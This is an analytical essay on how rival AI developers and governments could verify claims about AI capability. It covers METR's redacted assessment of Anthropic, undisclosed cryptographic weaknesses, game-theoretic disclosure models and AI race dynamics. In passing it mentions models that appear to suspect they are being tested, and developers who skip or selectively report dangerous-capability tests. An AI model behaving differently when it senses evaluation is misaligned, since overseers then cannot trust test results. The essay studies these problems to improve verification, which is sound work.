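In 2026 AI companies themselves began to use human intermediaries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

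### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its first big test of this arrangement, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and took no payment. They interviewed about fifteen members of staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

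The public got METR's conclusion but only part of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the right to disclose redactions, a company could cut the inconvenient evidence and leave readers thinking they had seen the whole case.

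An outsider with access can also catch a statement that is defensible but misleading. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low at the time, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

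Readers had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they could not see, and METR says much of it was ambiguous. They also had to trust that the records Anthropic supplied were genuine and complete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think the evidence persuaded them. But the finding did not clearly go against Anthropic's interests, since investors may like to hear that a company preparing a share offering is progressing twice as fast.

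Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter under the same heading, Byrne (2026) replied that the reason for not publishing secrets did not justify withholding them from a committee that would see them in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If METR's word did not satisfy an elected committee in a friendly country, it would probably be less likely to satisfy a rival government, especially as METR is based in California and the rival would have had no say in choosing it.

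METR's figures also show how hard it can be to turn real evidence into a yes-or-no verdict. White mentions that Anthropic's chief executive wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. METR's main measurement was a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR could have given a confident verdict if the limit were 5 times the old rate, but not if it were 2.5 times.

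### The unnamed cryptographic weaknesses

Britain's cyber agency came closer to giving a plain verdict in December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, but gave no details. Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack two days earlier, and outsiders could not tell whether the warning referred to it. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the warning did not refer to Anthropic's research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The confusion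 about which discovery the NSA meant shows why the parties to a deal should agree on the exact question before anyone answers it.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic came forward with a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Neither company will publish its methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

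The public therefore had to trust that the weaknesses existed and that they posed no immediate threat. The confirmations were less independent than their number suggests. Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and his remarks leave it unclear whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves. The companies also stood to gain from advertising what their unreleased models could do. But they brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would have had little reason to do if the weaknesses weren't real. A false confirmation would also put the agencies' reputations at risk, because cryptographers will be able to check the methods if they ever become public.

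A demonstration can reduce the need for trust. In cryptography, someone who has found a practical enough attack on a cipher can prove it by decrypting a sceptic's message, without revealing anything about the method. An AI developer that trails the leader could prove some of its strengths in the same way, by having an unreleased model solve problems the leader chose. But a demonstration cannot prove that a developer lacks a capability or has stayed under a limit. For those claims, the other side has to rely on someone or something that has seen the records.

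## Whether the parties would volunteer verified claims

An AI verifier can examine only the records it is given. A government can order its own companies to open their files, but it can't order a rival government to do the same, so the laggard in the earlier example would have to volunteer its records. A well-known result in economics suggests that it would, because once proof is available, anyone who withholds it seems to have something to hide.

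### What a rival infers from silence

If a seller can prove the quality of his product to a buyer who will buy more if she thinks it is better, he always wants to distinguish himself from sellers of anything worse. As a result, all sellers end up revealing their quality, which economists call unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) sets it out in these terms.

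Suppose a laggard's capability level is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the leader considers each equally likely. The laggard can have a verifier prove its exact level, or it can say nothing. The leader offers better terms when it expects a higher level, so every laggard wants the leader's estimate to be as high as possible.

If no laggard ever disclosed its level, the leader would learn nothing from silence and would treat a silent laggard as average, which is 3. A laggard at level 4 or 5 would do better by proving its level. The leader knows this, so it concludes that a silent laggard is at level 1, 2 or 3 and treats it as a 2. A laggard at level 3 would then rather prove its level, and by the same reasoning so would one at level 2, so the leader ends up treating any silent laggard as a 1.

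| Levels still silent | Leader treats silence as | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The parties can work through this reasoning before they meet, so the leader may not need to demand an inspection. A laggard at level 1 can still stay silent, but the leader will know from its silence that it is at level 1.

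Before the verifier existed, the leader treated every laggard as if it were at level 3. Once it exists, the leader treats a laggard at level 5 as two levels stronger than before and one at level 1 as two levels weaker. Weak parties therefore have a reason to oppose creating a verifier, because they can't protect themselves by declining to use it once it exists.

The argument needs several conditions to hold together:

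- The laggard has evidence that it cannot fake, and the leader knows that it has it.
- Disclosure costs the laggard nothing, and the leader cannot use what it learns to do harm.
- The leader is suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence.
- A slightly better opinion of the laggard always earns it a slightly better outcome.
- Every laggard wants to look as strong as possible, and the leader knows this.

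### Honest reasons for silence

A laggard may say nothing because it has no proof to offer, a case the economist Ronald Dye studied in 1985. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) explains that a party with evidence in Dye's model can pretend to have none, and that unraveling fails because nobody can prove that they lack evidence.

Suppose there are 100 laggards, 20 at each level from 1 to 5, and half of those at each level have evidence. Those with evidence at levels 3, 4 and 5 disclose it. The silent group consists of 50 laggards without evidence, whose average level is 3, and 20 laggards at levels 1 and 2 who hide their evidence, whose average is 1.5. The average for all 70 is about 2.57. A laggard at level 2 would rather have the leader treat it as 2.57 than prove that it is a 2, so it stays silent. This mostly hurts strong laggards without evidence, because the leader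 treats them as 2.57 too.

As more parties get access to verification, silence becomes harder to excuse. If 90% of the laggards had evidence, only those at level 1 would hide it, and the leader would estimate a silent laggard's level at about 1.71. Today, a developer can plausibly say that it cannot prove its claims, because much of the necessary technology does not exist.

A party can also disclose only some of its evidence. In Jiang's example, a new hedge fund trades with its own money before it approaches investors. Investors don't know when the trading started, so the manager can leave out a bad first few months, and investors discount whatever record they see. An AI developer is in a similar position when it reports a test score and outsiders don't know how many other tests it ran. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that this uncertainty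 can hurt the party making the report. In their model, the party commits publicly to one experiment but can run more in private and choose which results to reveal. If it might gain from picking results, and its audience is unsure enough how many more experiments it can run, it always does worse than if it could commit to reporting everything. A developer with good results might therefore welcome a verifier that counts its tests.

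A party can also avoid disclosing bad news by not looking for it. In Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024), one party investigates a question in secret and then reports to another. If it can prove news better than its audience already expects, it ends up revealing everything it has found and influences the audience only through what it chose not to investigate. A developer that expects to have to disclose a dangerous capability might skip the test for it.

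Disclosure can also involve a loss. Suppose all the laggards have evidence again, but each one that proves its level loses the equivalent of 0.6 of a level. Laggards at levels 4 and 5 still disclose, since even a 4 is left with 3.4, which is better than the leader's initial reading of 3. The leader then reads silence as a 2, so a laggard at level 3 discloses because it is left with 2.4. That lowers the reading to 1.5. A laggard at level 2 would be left with only 1.4, so it stays silent and the process stops.

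A more suspicious leader could get more laggards to prove their level at the same cost. If the leader assumed that silence meant level 1, a laggard at level 2 would pay to prove its level, because 1.4 is better than 1. Only laggards at level 1 would then stay silent, so the leader's assumption would be correct. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone.

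### Audiences that are not suspicious enough

Real audiences may be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders could disclose private information to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they had not been told. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so they seem to have withheld bad news because they correctly expected to benefit from doing so.

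In the five-level example, this matters even if the leader is not very naive. Suppose the leader adjusts only halfway from its initial reading of 3 towards the correct one. If laggards at levels 1 and 2 hide, the correct reading is 1.5, but the leader settles on 2.25. A laggard at level 2 then gains by staying silent, even though disclosure is free and everyone has evidence.

Governments employ analysts whose job is to suspect their rivals, so they may do better than the participants in the experiment. But they get less of the feedback that would help them improve. Two countries may negotiate a limit on AI development only once, and each may take years to learn what the other was hiding, if it ever does.

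### Why proof may earn nothing

In the five-level example, a little more proof always brings slightly better terms, but many real decisions are less flexible. Titova and Zhang point out that if a buyer can only buy or not buy, a seller of excellent goods may not mind being confused with a seller of worse ones, as long as the buyer still buys.

Suppose the leader will sign a treaty only if it expects the laggard's level to be at least 3.5, and the laggard may prove a vague claim instead of its exact level. In one equilibrium, laggards at levels 4 and 5 prove their levels and the leader rejects everyone else. In another, laggards at levels 2 through 5 prove only that they are above level 1. Their average is exactly 3.5, so the leader signs with all of them. The strongest laggards gain nothing by proving more, because they already have a treaty. But the leader has also signed with laggards at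 levels 2 and 3, which it would have rejected if it had known their levels. It could avoid this by insisting on proof of level 4 or above, so the side that receives a verdict has a reason to help choose the question.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a seller whose product quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The buyer will buy the product with an add-on if she expects its quality to be at least 0.75, and the seller profits only from this bundle. If every seller revealed his exact quality, a quarter of them would sell the bundle. But a seller can instead prove only that his quality is above 0.5. If all sellers above 0.5 do this, the buyer expects an average quality of 0.75 and buys, so half of all sellers succeed. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang found that the same setting can also support full disclosure, much heavier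 withholding, and any level of seller profit in between.

Parties can also be discouraged from disclosing information when the other side can tailor its response closely to what it learns. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she does, the monopolist charges her that amount and she gains nothing from the purchase.

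A strong laggard has the same problem in the earlier example with a prize of 100. Conflict is worth 50 to it, and if it proves its strength, the leader offers exactly 50. The laggard is no better off than if it had kept quiet, received an offer of 20 and fought. A weak laggard gets 20 with or without a verifier. The leader therefore gets the whole benefit of a perfect verifier. If submitting to verification would make a strong laggard even slightly worse off, it will refuse, and conflict will remain as likely as before.

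The leader could make disclosure worthwhile for a strong laggard by offering it 55. That would leave the leader with 45 instead of 50, still well above the 30 it expects from a conflict. But once it has seen the proof, it has no reason to offer more than 50. The laggard will expect this and want a binding promise before it discloses anything.

Ali and colleagues studied a broad class of cases in which a party never gains by revealing everything. They found that voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any outcome the party could have reached by committing beforehand to a rule for what it would report. These outcomes include full disclosure, no disclosure and many in between. A negotiator therefore can't predict how much a rival will volunteer just from knowing that a reliable verifier exists. The negotiator also needs to know how the rival expects its silence to be interpreted,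 which both sides may be able to influence before talks begin.

### Claims about AI point both ways

The last condition for unraveling is that everyone knows which way a party wants to be misjudged. For AI developers, this depends on the audience. They want to look strong to investors, and their governments want to look strong when they bargain by threat. But developers want to look weak, or at least safe, to a regulator who might restrict them or a rival who might attack. A public statement reaches all these audiences at once, as when investors and foreign governments both read what OpenAI and Anthropic announced about the cryptographic weaknesses.

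Suppose that, in the five-level example, a rival would attack any laggard that proved it was at level 5, and the attack would wipe out everything the laggard gained from its reputation. Laggards at level 5 would then stay silent, as those at levels 1 and 2 already do, while those at levels 3 and 4 would still disclose. The silent group's average level would be about 2.67, but an investor who hears nothing could be dealing with one of the weakest developers or with the strongest.

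The preferences can also form a circle, where a strong developer would like to pass for weak and a weak one would like to pass for strong. Whichever type the other party infers from silence, the opposite type has a reason to stay silent, so no interpretation of silence makes both speak. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, cite a proof by Jeanne Hagenbach and colleagues that full unraveling is guaranteed when there are no such circles.

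Silence may be the most stable outcome when proof in either direction would harm the party disclosing it. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) describe a centrist politician who knows whether the country needs a left-wing or a right-wing government. Voters who learned the answer would elect the appropriate challenger, but voters who are unsure prefer to keep the centrist. Standard theory allows an equilibrium in which voters learn the truth because they treat silence as a sign of one particular answer. Gieczewski and Titova think this is implausible, because the politician has the same reason to keep quiet in both cases and could say so. When they require an equilibrium to survive such announcements, only silence remains. A state that expects pressure if it looks weak and an attack if it looks strong is in a similar position, and may adopt a policy of silence towards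 rivals with opposite worries.

Sending a confidential verdict to only one audience can restore a clear incentive. A developer could prove its strength to an investor without telling a regulator, if nothing leaked. This works less well between rival states, because the government that makes the offer may also be the one that would attack.

Claims about compliance are simpler than claims about strength, since every party to a treaty wants its partners to believe it is complying. Refusing inspection should therefore suggest a violation, unless compliant parties also have good reasons to refuse. Suppose 80 of 100 developers comply with a limit, but 20 of those 80 refuse inspection to protect their secrets. If all 20 violators also refuse, a developer that refuses has a 50% chance of being a violator. If 15 of the 20 compliant refusers then agreed to inspection by a verifier that exposed fewer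 secrets, that chance would rise to 80%. Such a verifier can therefore help identify violators even if none of them ever submits to inspection.

### When proof of strength exposes a weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton show how the fear of exploitation can prevent unraveling even when all the evidence is genuine. Their example works like the leader's offer to the laggard, except that two countries are disputing a territory, and the one receiving the offer has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors measuring that country's strength would also discover where its weak point is.

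In the leader and laggard example, suppose that a surprise attack on the right place would gain the leader 10 and lose the laggard 15, while an attack on the wrong place would lose the leader 12. A leader that had to guess would lose 1 on average, so it doesn't launch a surprise attack. If a strong laggard admits inspectors, the leader offers it 50 but then attacks the weak point the inspection revealed, which leaves the laggard with 35. If the laggard refuses inspection, the leader offers 20 and the laggard fights, which is worth 50 to it. A strong laggard therefore refuses to prove its strength, and conflict occurs 40% of the time, as it did when no proof was available.

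Data centres could have weak points of this kind. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors sent to certify how much computing power a site contains might also learn what security systems protect it. Some verification methods could reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a neural network may not divide cleanly into the part a rival needs to see and the parts the rival could exploit.

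If the laggard could prove its strength and nothing else, its weak point would no longer be a reason to refuse. Gieczewski and Titova reach a similar conclusion in a model where a party benefits from proving one fact about itself but suffers from revealing another. In the outcome that survives their test, strong parties prove their strength together and conceal everything else. An AI verifier that released only the word "strong" would make this possible. But the strong laggard would still face the other problem, that the leader has no reason to reward it for coming forward.

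### Disclosing only to a rival that has bound itself

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose a way to deal with both problems. Each party hands its decisions over to a device, such as a computer program, that can inspect the other party's device before acting. The device determines whether to disclose its owner's private information and what action to take. It discloses the information only if the other device is bound to carry out the agreed plan. Otherwise, it withholds the information and carries out a punishment.

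The laggard's device would open its records only if the leader's device was bound to offer 55 to a strong laggard and 20 to a weak one, and not to exploit the weak point. A strong laggard would get 55 instead of the 50 it expects from conflict. The leader's average payoff would rise from 60 to 66, and nobody would fight. A weak laggard could not claim the 55, because the disclosure has to be true. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, parties could tie their actions to each other's devices but could not prove private information, so a plan could work only if nobody would gain by lying about their type.

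DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support an outcome in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The parties' actions must be able to bring it about, and it must give each party, whatever its type, at least as much on average as that party could secure if the others did their best to punish it. A party that abandons the plan faces punishment from rivals that have shared their information with one another but not with it, so it can't gain by leaving.

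The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the parties will choose. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the example, the countries divide the territory according to their chances of winning, so a strong laggard gets 60 and a weak one gets 30. The leader would then average 58, less than the 60 it averages by gambling on a low offer. The plan is still an equilibrium, because the laggard's device would fight if the leader chose any other device, and constant conflict is worth only 48 to the leader. But a leader with any influence over the division would hold out for one that gave a strong laggard closer to 55 and a weak one closer to 20. The parties would have to bargain over the devices, and that bargaining could fail too.

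These devices can also help in a race where disclosure exposes no weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton use an auction in which two firms bid for a prize and the higher bidder wins, but both pay what they bid, just as the loser of a technology race doesn't get its money back. Each firm privately knows what the prize is worth to it, a value between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value although both could prove it, and a firm that values the prize at 0.8 can expect to gain 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms could reveal their values and let the one with the higher value win with a token bid while the other bids nothing. The firm that values the prize at 0.8 could then expect to gain almost 0.64. The losing firm could easily beat a token bid, so the plan works only if both programs are binding.

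The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each party must be able to prove exactly what type it is, agree with the others on the initial probability of each type, and bind itself completely to its device's output. In the simplest version, the devices cooperate only with the exact devices named in the plan, so a program that behaved identically but was written differently would trigger the punishment.

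To relax that last requirement, DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a program that works out how the other program would treat it and responds in kind. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If the chance is 1%, a cheat can gain on average at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game, according to their formula.

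Reading the other side's program could reveal the secrets that the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest, as one option, that AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can't act on the outside world. The copies would report only what the devices had decided, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose. This is close to the AI verifier described earlier, except that the process would also determine what each side does with the verdict.

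DiGiovanni and Clifton present the devices as an ideal to work towards, since neither human institutions nor AI systems had this degree of transparency and commitment when they wrote. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical to make agents reveal their strategies or source code, and that devices from different developers may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton also worry that independently trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate in advance. A more basic difficulty for rival states is that the leader has to show that the program controls the leader's actions, because a government that can switch the program off after reading the laggard's records is not bound by it.

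## When developers do not know what their own systems can do

DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices can disclose a laggard's strength only if the laggard knows how strong it is, and an AI developer may not know. Users have found abilities in released models that the developers' own tests had missed. Test results can also depend heavily on how much effort the testers put in, and some models show signs of suspecting that they are being tested.

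When developers don't know what their own systems can do, a deal often isn't harder to reach, because a side that doesn't know its own strength has no private information about it to exploit.

### Bargaining over a shared estimate

In the offer example, the laggard knew whether it was weak or strong. Suppose instead that it is as unsure as the leader, and both put the chance that it is strong at 40%. Its average chance of winning is then 42% (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60), so it expects conflict to be worth 32 after subtracting the cost of 10. The leader offers 32, and the laggard accepts.

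| Who knows whether the laggard is strong | Leader offers | Chance of conflict | Leader's average | Laggard's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 32 | 0% | 68 | 32 |
| Only the laggard | 20 | 40% | 60 | 32 |
| Both sides | 20 or 50 | 0% | 68 | 32 |

When neither side knows what the systems can do, the leader does as well as it would with a perfect verifier. Conflict occurs only when one side knows more than the other.

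The example assumes that both sides care only about average payoffs. If they dislike risk, they prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average payoff, so they will accept more settlements. Governments may well behave this way. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states on average act more prudently when the outcome of a war is more uncertain.

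Shared ignorance may not last, though, because the laggard can gain by secretly testing its system. If the leader still thought it ignorant, the laggard could accept 32 if its system was weak and fight if it was strong, which would be worth 39.2 on average instead of 32. A leader that suspected a secret test would go back to offering 20, and a laggard that had not run one would refuse, since conflict is worth 32 to it. A verifier would then be most useful if it could confirm that the laggard has not run the test. This is hard to prove, for the same reason that it is hard to prove there are no secret data centres.

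### When both sides see the same evidence and disagree

As Fearon allowed, two sides can also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose a leader and a laggard are dividing 100, and each would lose 10 from conflict, whoever won. Both have read the same test reports, but the leader puts its chance of winning at 70% and the laggard puts its own at 60%. The leader therefore wants at least 60 and the laggard at least 50, so no split will satisfy both. A deal is possible as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 120%, because conflict would lose the two sides 20 between them. If they would lose less from conflict, a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a deal.

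The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that diplomacy before a war usually failed because the parties disagreed about their relative bargaining power. Political scientists call this disagreement mutual optimism, and they are divided over whether it can lead rational parties to fight.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states, and used a bet to illustrate why. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Suppose both would bet with a 4 or more. A 4 could then tie at best, so both should decline with a 4. Once both bet only with a 5 or more, the same reasoning rules out a 5. If both bet only with a 6, they can only tie and lose the fee, so they never bet.

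Their theorem extends this to war. It assumes that the two sides start from the same beliefs, that war happens only if both choose it, and that both can see when it is about to happen. Either side can instead choose a negotiated settlement, whose terms don't depend on which side chose it. Under these conditions there is no equilibrium with war, because each side would infer from the other's willingness to fight that its own chances were worse than it had thought. The result holds even if the parties ignore some bad news. But it can fail if their initial beliefs differ for reasons other than private information, as may be true of two governments that interpret the same test reports differently.

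Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that Fey and Ramsay's theorem holds only because it assumes one side can impose peace on the other. In one of their examples, war is worth a quarter of the prize to each side, while the settlement gives one side four fifths and the other one fifth. The side that gets one fifth would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because its rival can prevent war by choosing to negotiate.

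Slantchev and Tarar showed that in a simple model where one side makes an offer and the other can accept it or fight, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic. The same is true of the leader and laggard here. The leader is optimistic if it puts the chance that the laggard is strong below 0.6, and the laggard is optimistic if it is strong.

Fey and Ramsay attributed conflict in such cases to the rules of the model rather than to optimism. Once the laggard refuses 20, the leader knows its opponent is strong and would gladly offer 50, but the rules don't allow another offer. Slantchev and Tarar answered that with three or more types of opponent, a leader may still be too optimistic to offer enough after one refusal. They added that a leader that could always prevent war by reopening talks would never have to concede anything. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to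 Fight*, maintained that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

Much of this dispute is about what to call the cause, since both pairs of researchers accept that hidden strength can lead to war when one side makes a firm offer. Slantchev and Tarar's model fits AI more closely, because a developer can keep racing without its rival's consent.

A rival's eagerness to race is weak evidence of its strength. Debs (2020) points out in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that a country may attack because it is resolute, even if it expects to lose. Russian officials in July 1914 arguably had little confidence in victory but still preferred war. An AI developer might likewise race to please investors, whatever it thinks of its chances. Its rival then has little reason to revise its estimate of its own chances,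 so both can stay optimistic.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that disagreements about what the evidence means are harder to settle for AI than for nuclear weapons. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one of two Russian missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and trained experts could check the measurement against an objective standard. They argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration was also wide enough for an optimist and a pessimist to disagree.

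The parties could agree before a test how each possible result will affect the terms, so that they don't have to agree on what the result shows about the balance of power. Kreps suggests, more ambitiously, that governments and companies could use advanced AI to simulate crises, each on its own system but with common input assumptions and formats, so that their forecasts would move closer together. She recognises that leaders might rely too heavily on such systems and that the systems could compound flawed assumptions. A shared mistake would not prevent a deal, but it could lead both sides to sign a bad one.

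### Signing before the test

A test that both sides trust can also prevent a deal. Suppose two developers are evenly matched as far as anyone knows. The winner of a race would get 70 and the loser nothing, while a cap on development would give each 45. Each expects 35 on average from racing, so both prefer the cap. If a test then reveals which developer would win, that developer expects 70 from racing and will no longer accept 45.

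The cap is still worth more in total, 90 against 70, so a payment from the laggard could leave both better off than racing. The leader would sign if the laggard paid it at least 25. The laggard gets nothing from a race, so it would still gain from the cap after any payment below 45. If it paid 30, the leader would get 75 and the laggard 15. The deal therefore fails only if the laggard can't make the payment or the two can't trust each other's promises. The laggard might offer yearly instalments, for example, and stop paying once the leader had lost its advantage.

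They could also agree on the payment before the test, with 30 going to whichever developer turned out to be ahead. Each would still get 45 on average, and neither would gain by leaving after the result. Without that payment, the leader would gain 25 by leaving, so signing before the test would achieve little unless something bound the leader to the treaty.

Compensation need not be money. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Here the leader compensates the laggard because the leader wants the laggard's restraint. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

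Some tests reveal too little to break the deal. A developer that expects 70 if it wins will refuse a cap worth 45 only if its chance of winning is above 45/70, or about 64%. A test that raised one side's estimated chance from 50% to 60% would leave the deal intact without any payment.

How much a known lead matters depends on how predictable the technology is. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the front-runner's chance of winning, before either side gains speed by racing, is

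1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With a lead of 1, the front-runner's chance is 73% if σ is 1 and 62% if σ is 2. If the odds stayed the same when both raced, the front-runner in the example would refuse the cap in the more predictable case and sign it in the less predictable one, although its lead is the same in both.

An imprecise test can cause a different problem when the laggard already knows its strength and only the leader learns from the result. In the offer example, if the leader puts the chance of a strong laggard at 70%, it makes the safe offer of 50 and there is no conflict. Now suppose the leader has a test that is right 70% of the time. In 100 negotiations, the test labels 21 of the 70 strong laggards as weak, along with 21 of the 30 weak ones. After a result of "weak", the leader therefore sees an even chance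 that the laggard is strong, so it gambles on an offer of 20, which the 21 mislabelled laggards refuse. The test raises the risk of conflict from zero to 21%, but the leader still prefers to have it because its average payoff rises from 50 to 52.1.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) finds the same effect in a model with a continuous range of strengths. The side making the offer starts out believing its chance of victory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, while its opponent knows the true figure. The side making the offer then gets one piece of good or bad news, and good news is more likely the higher its true chance. If war would cost the two sides a combined fifth of the prize, Fey's formulas put the risk of war at 80% without news, 84% after bad news and about 67% after good news. After bad news, the side making the offer asks for less, but not by enough to offset the greater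 chance that its opponent is strong. Good and bad news are equally likely, so on average the risk falls to about 76%. Fey also shows that under some conditions even a long series of such signals will almost certainly raise the risk.

Rivals who see this danger might agree not to look at a result, but that promise is hard to keep. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses games between an attacker and a defender in which an AI system learns a hidden fact and can reveal it. In some of these games, the defender does worse with the system than without it. Binding the system in advance to stay silent would avoid the loss. Without that commitment, silence isn't credible, because the system has an incentive to disclose the fact once it has learned it. A developer with a favourable test result has a similar incentive to mention it in the next round of talks.

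### What rivals do with the information if there is no deal

If talks fail after a verifier has reported, the rivals race with better information about each other. Economic models of technology races suggest that the added information can make the race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

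Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race. The leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity *e*, the level that just stops the other team from trying to overtake it by cutting corners. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Publishing everything is the most dangerous policy when the teams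 are hostile and their capabilities vary widely, as in the top row. In the bottom row, it is safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can test the systems they have built, though the tests can miss things, so they are closer to the case in which each team knows its own capability.

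The model also assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this by letting luck play a part. They write each side's performance as *k*, again its capability minus its safety, and side 1 wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 0, each side is equally likely to win the race, and as *m* grows the model approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

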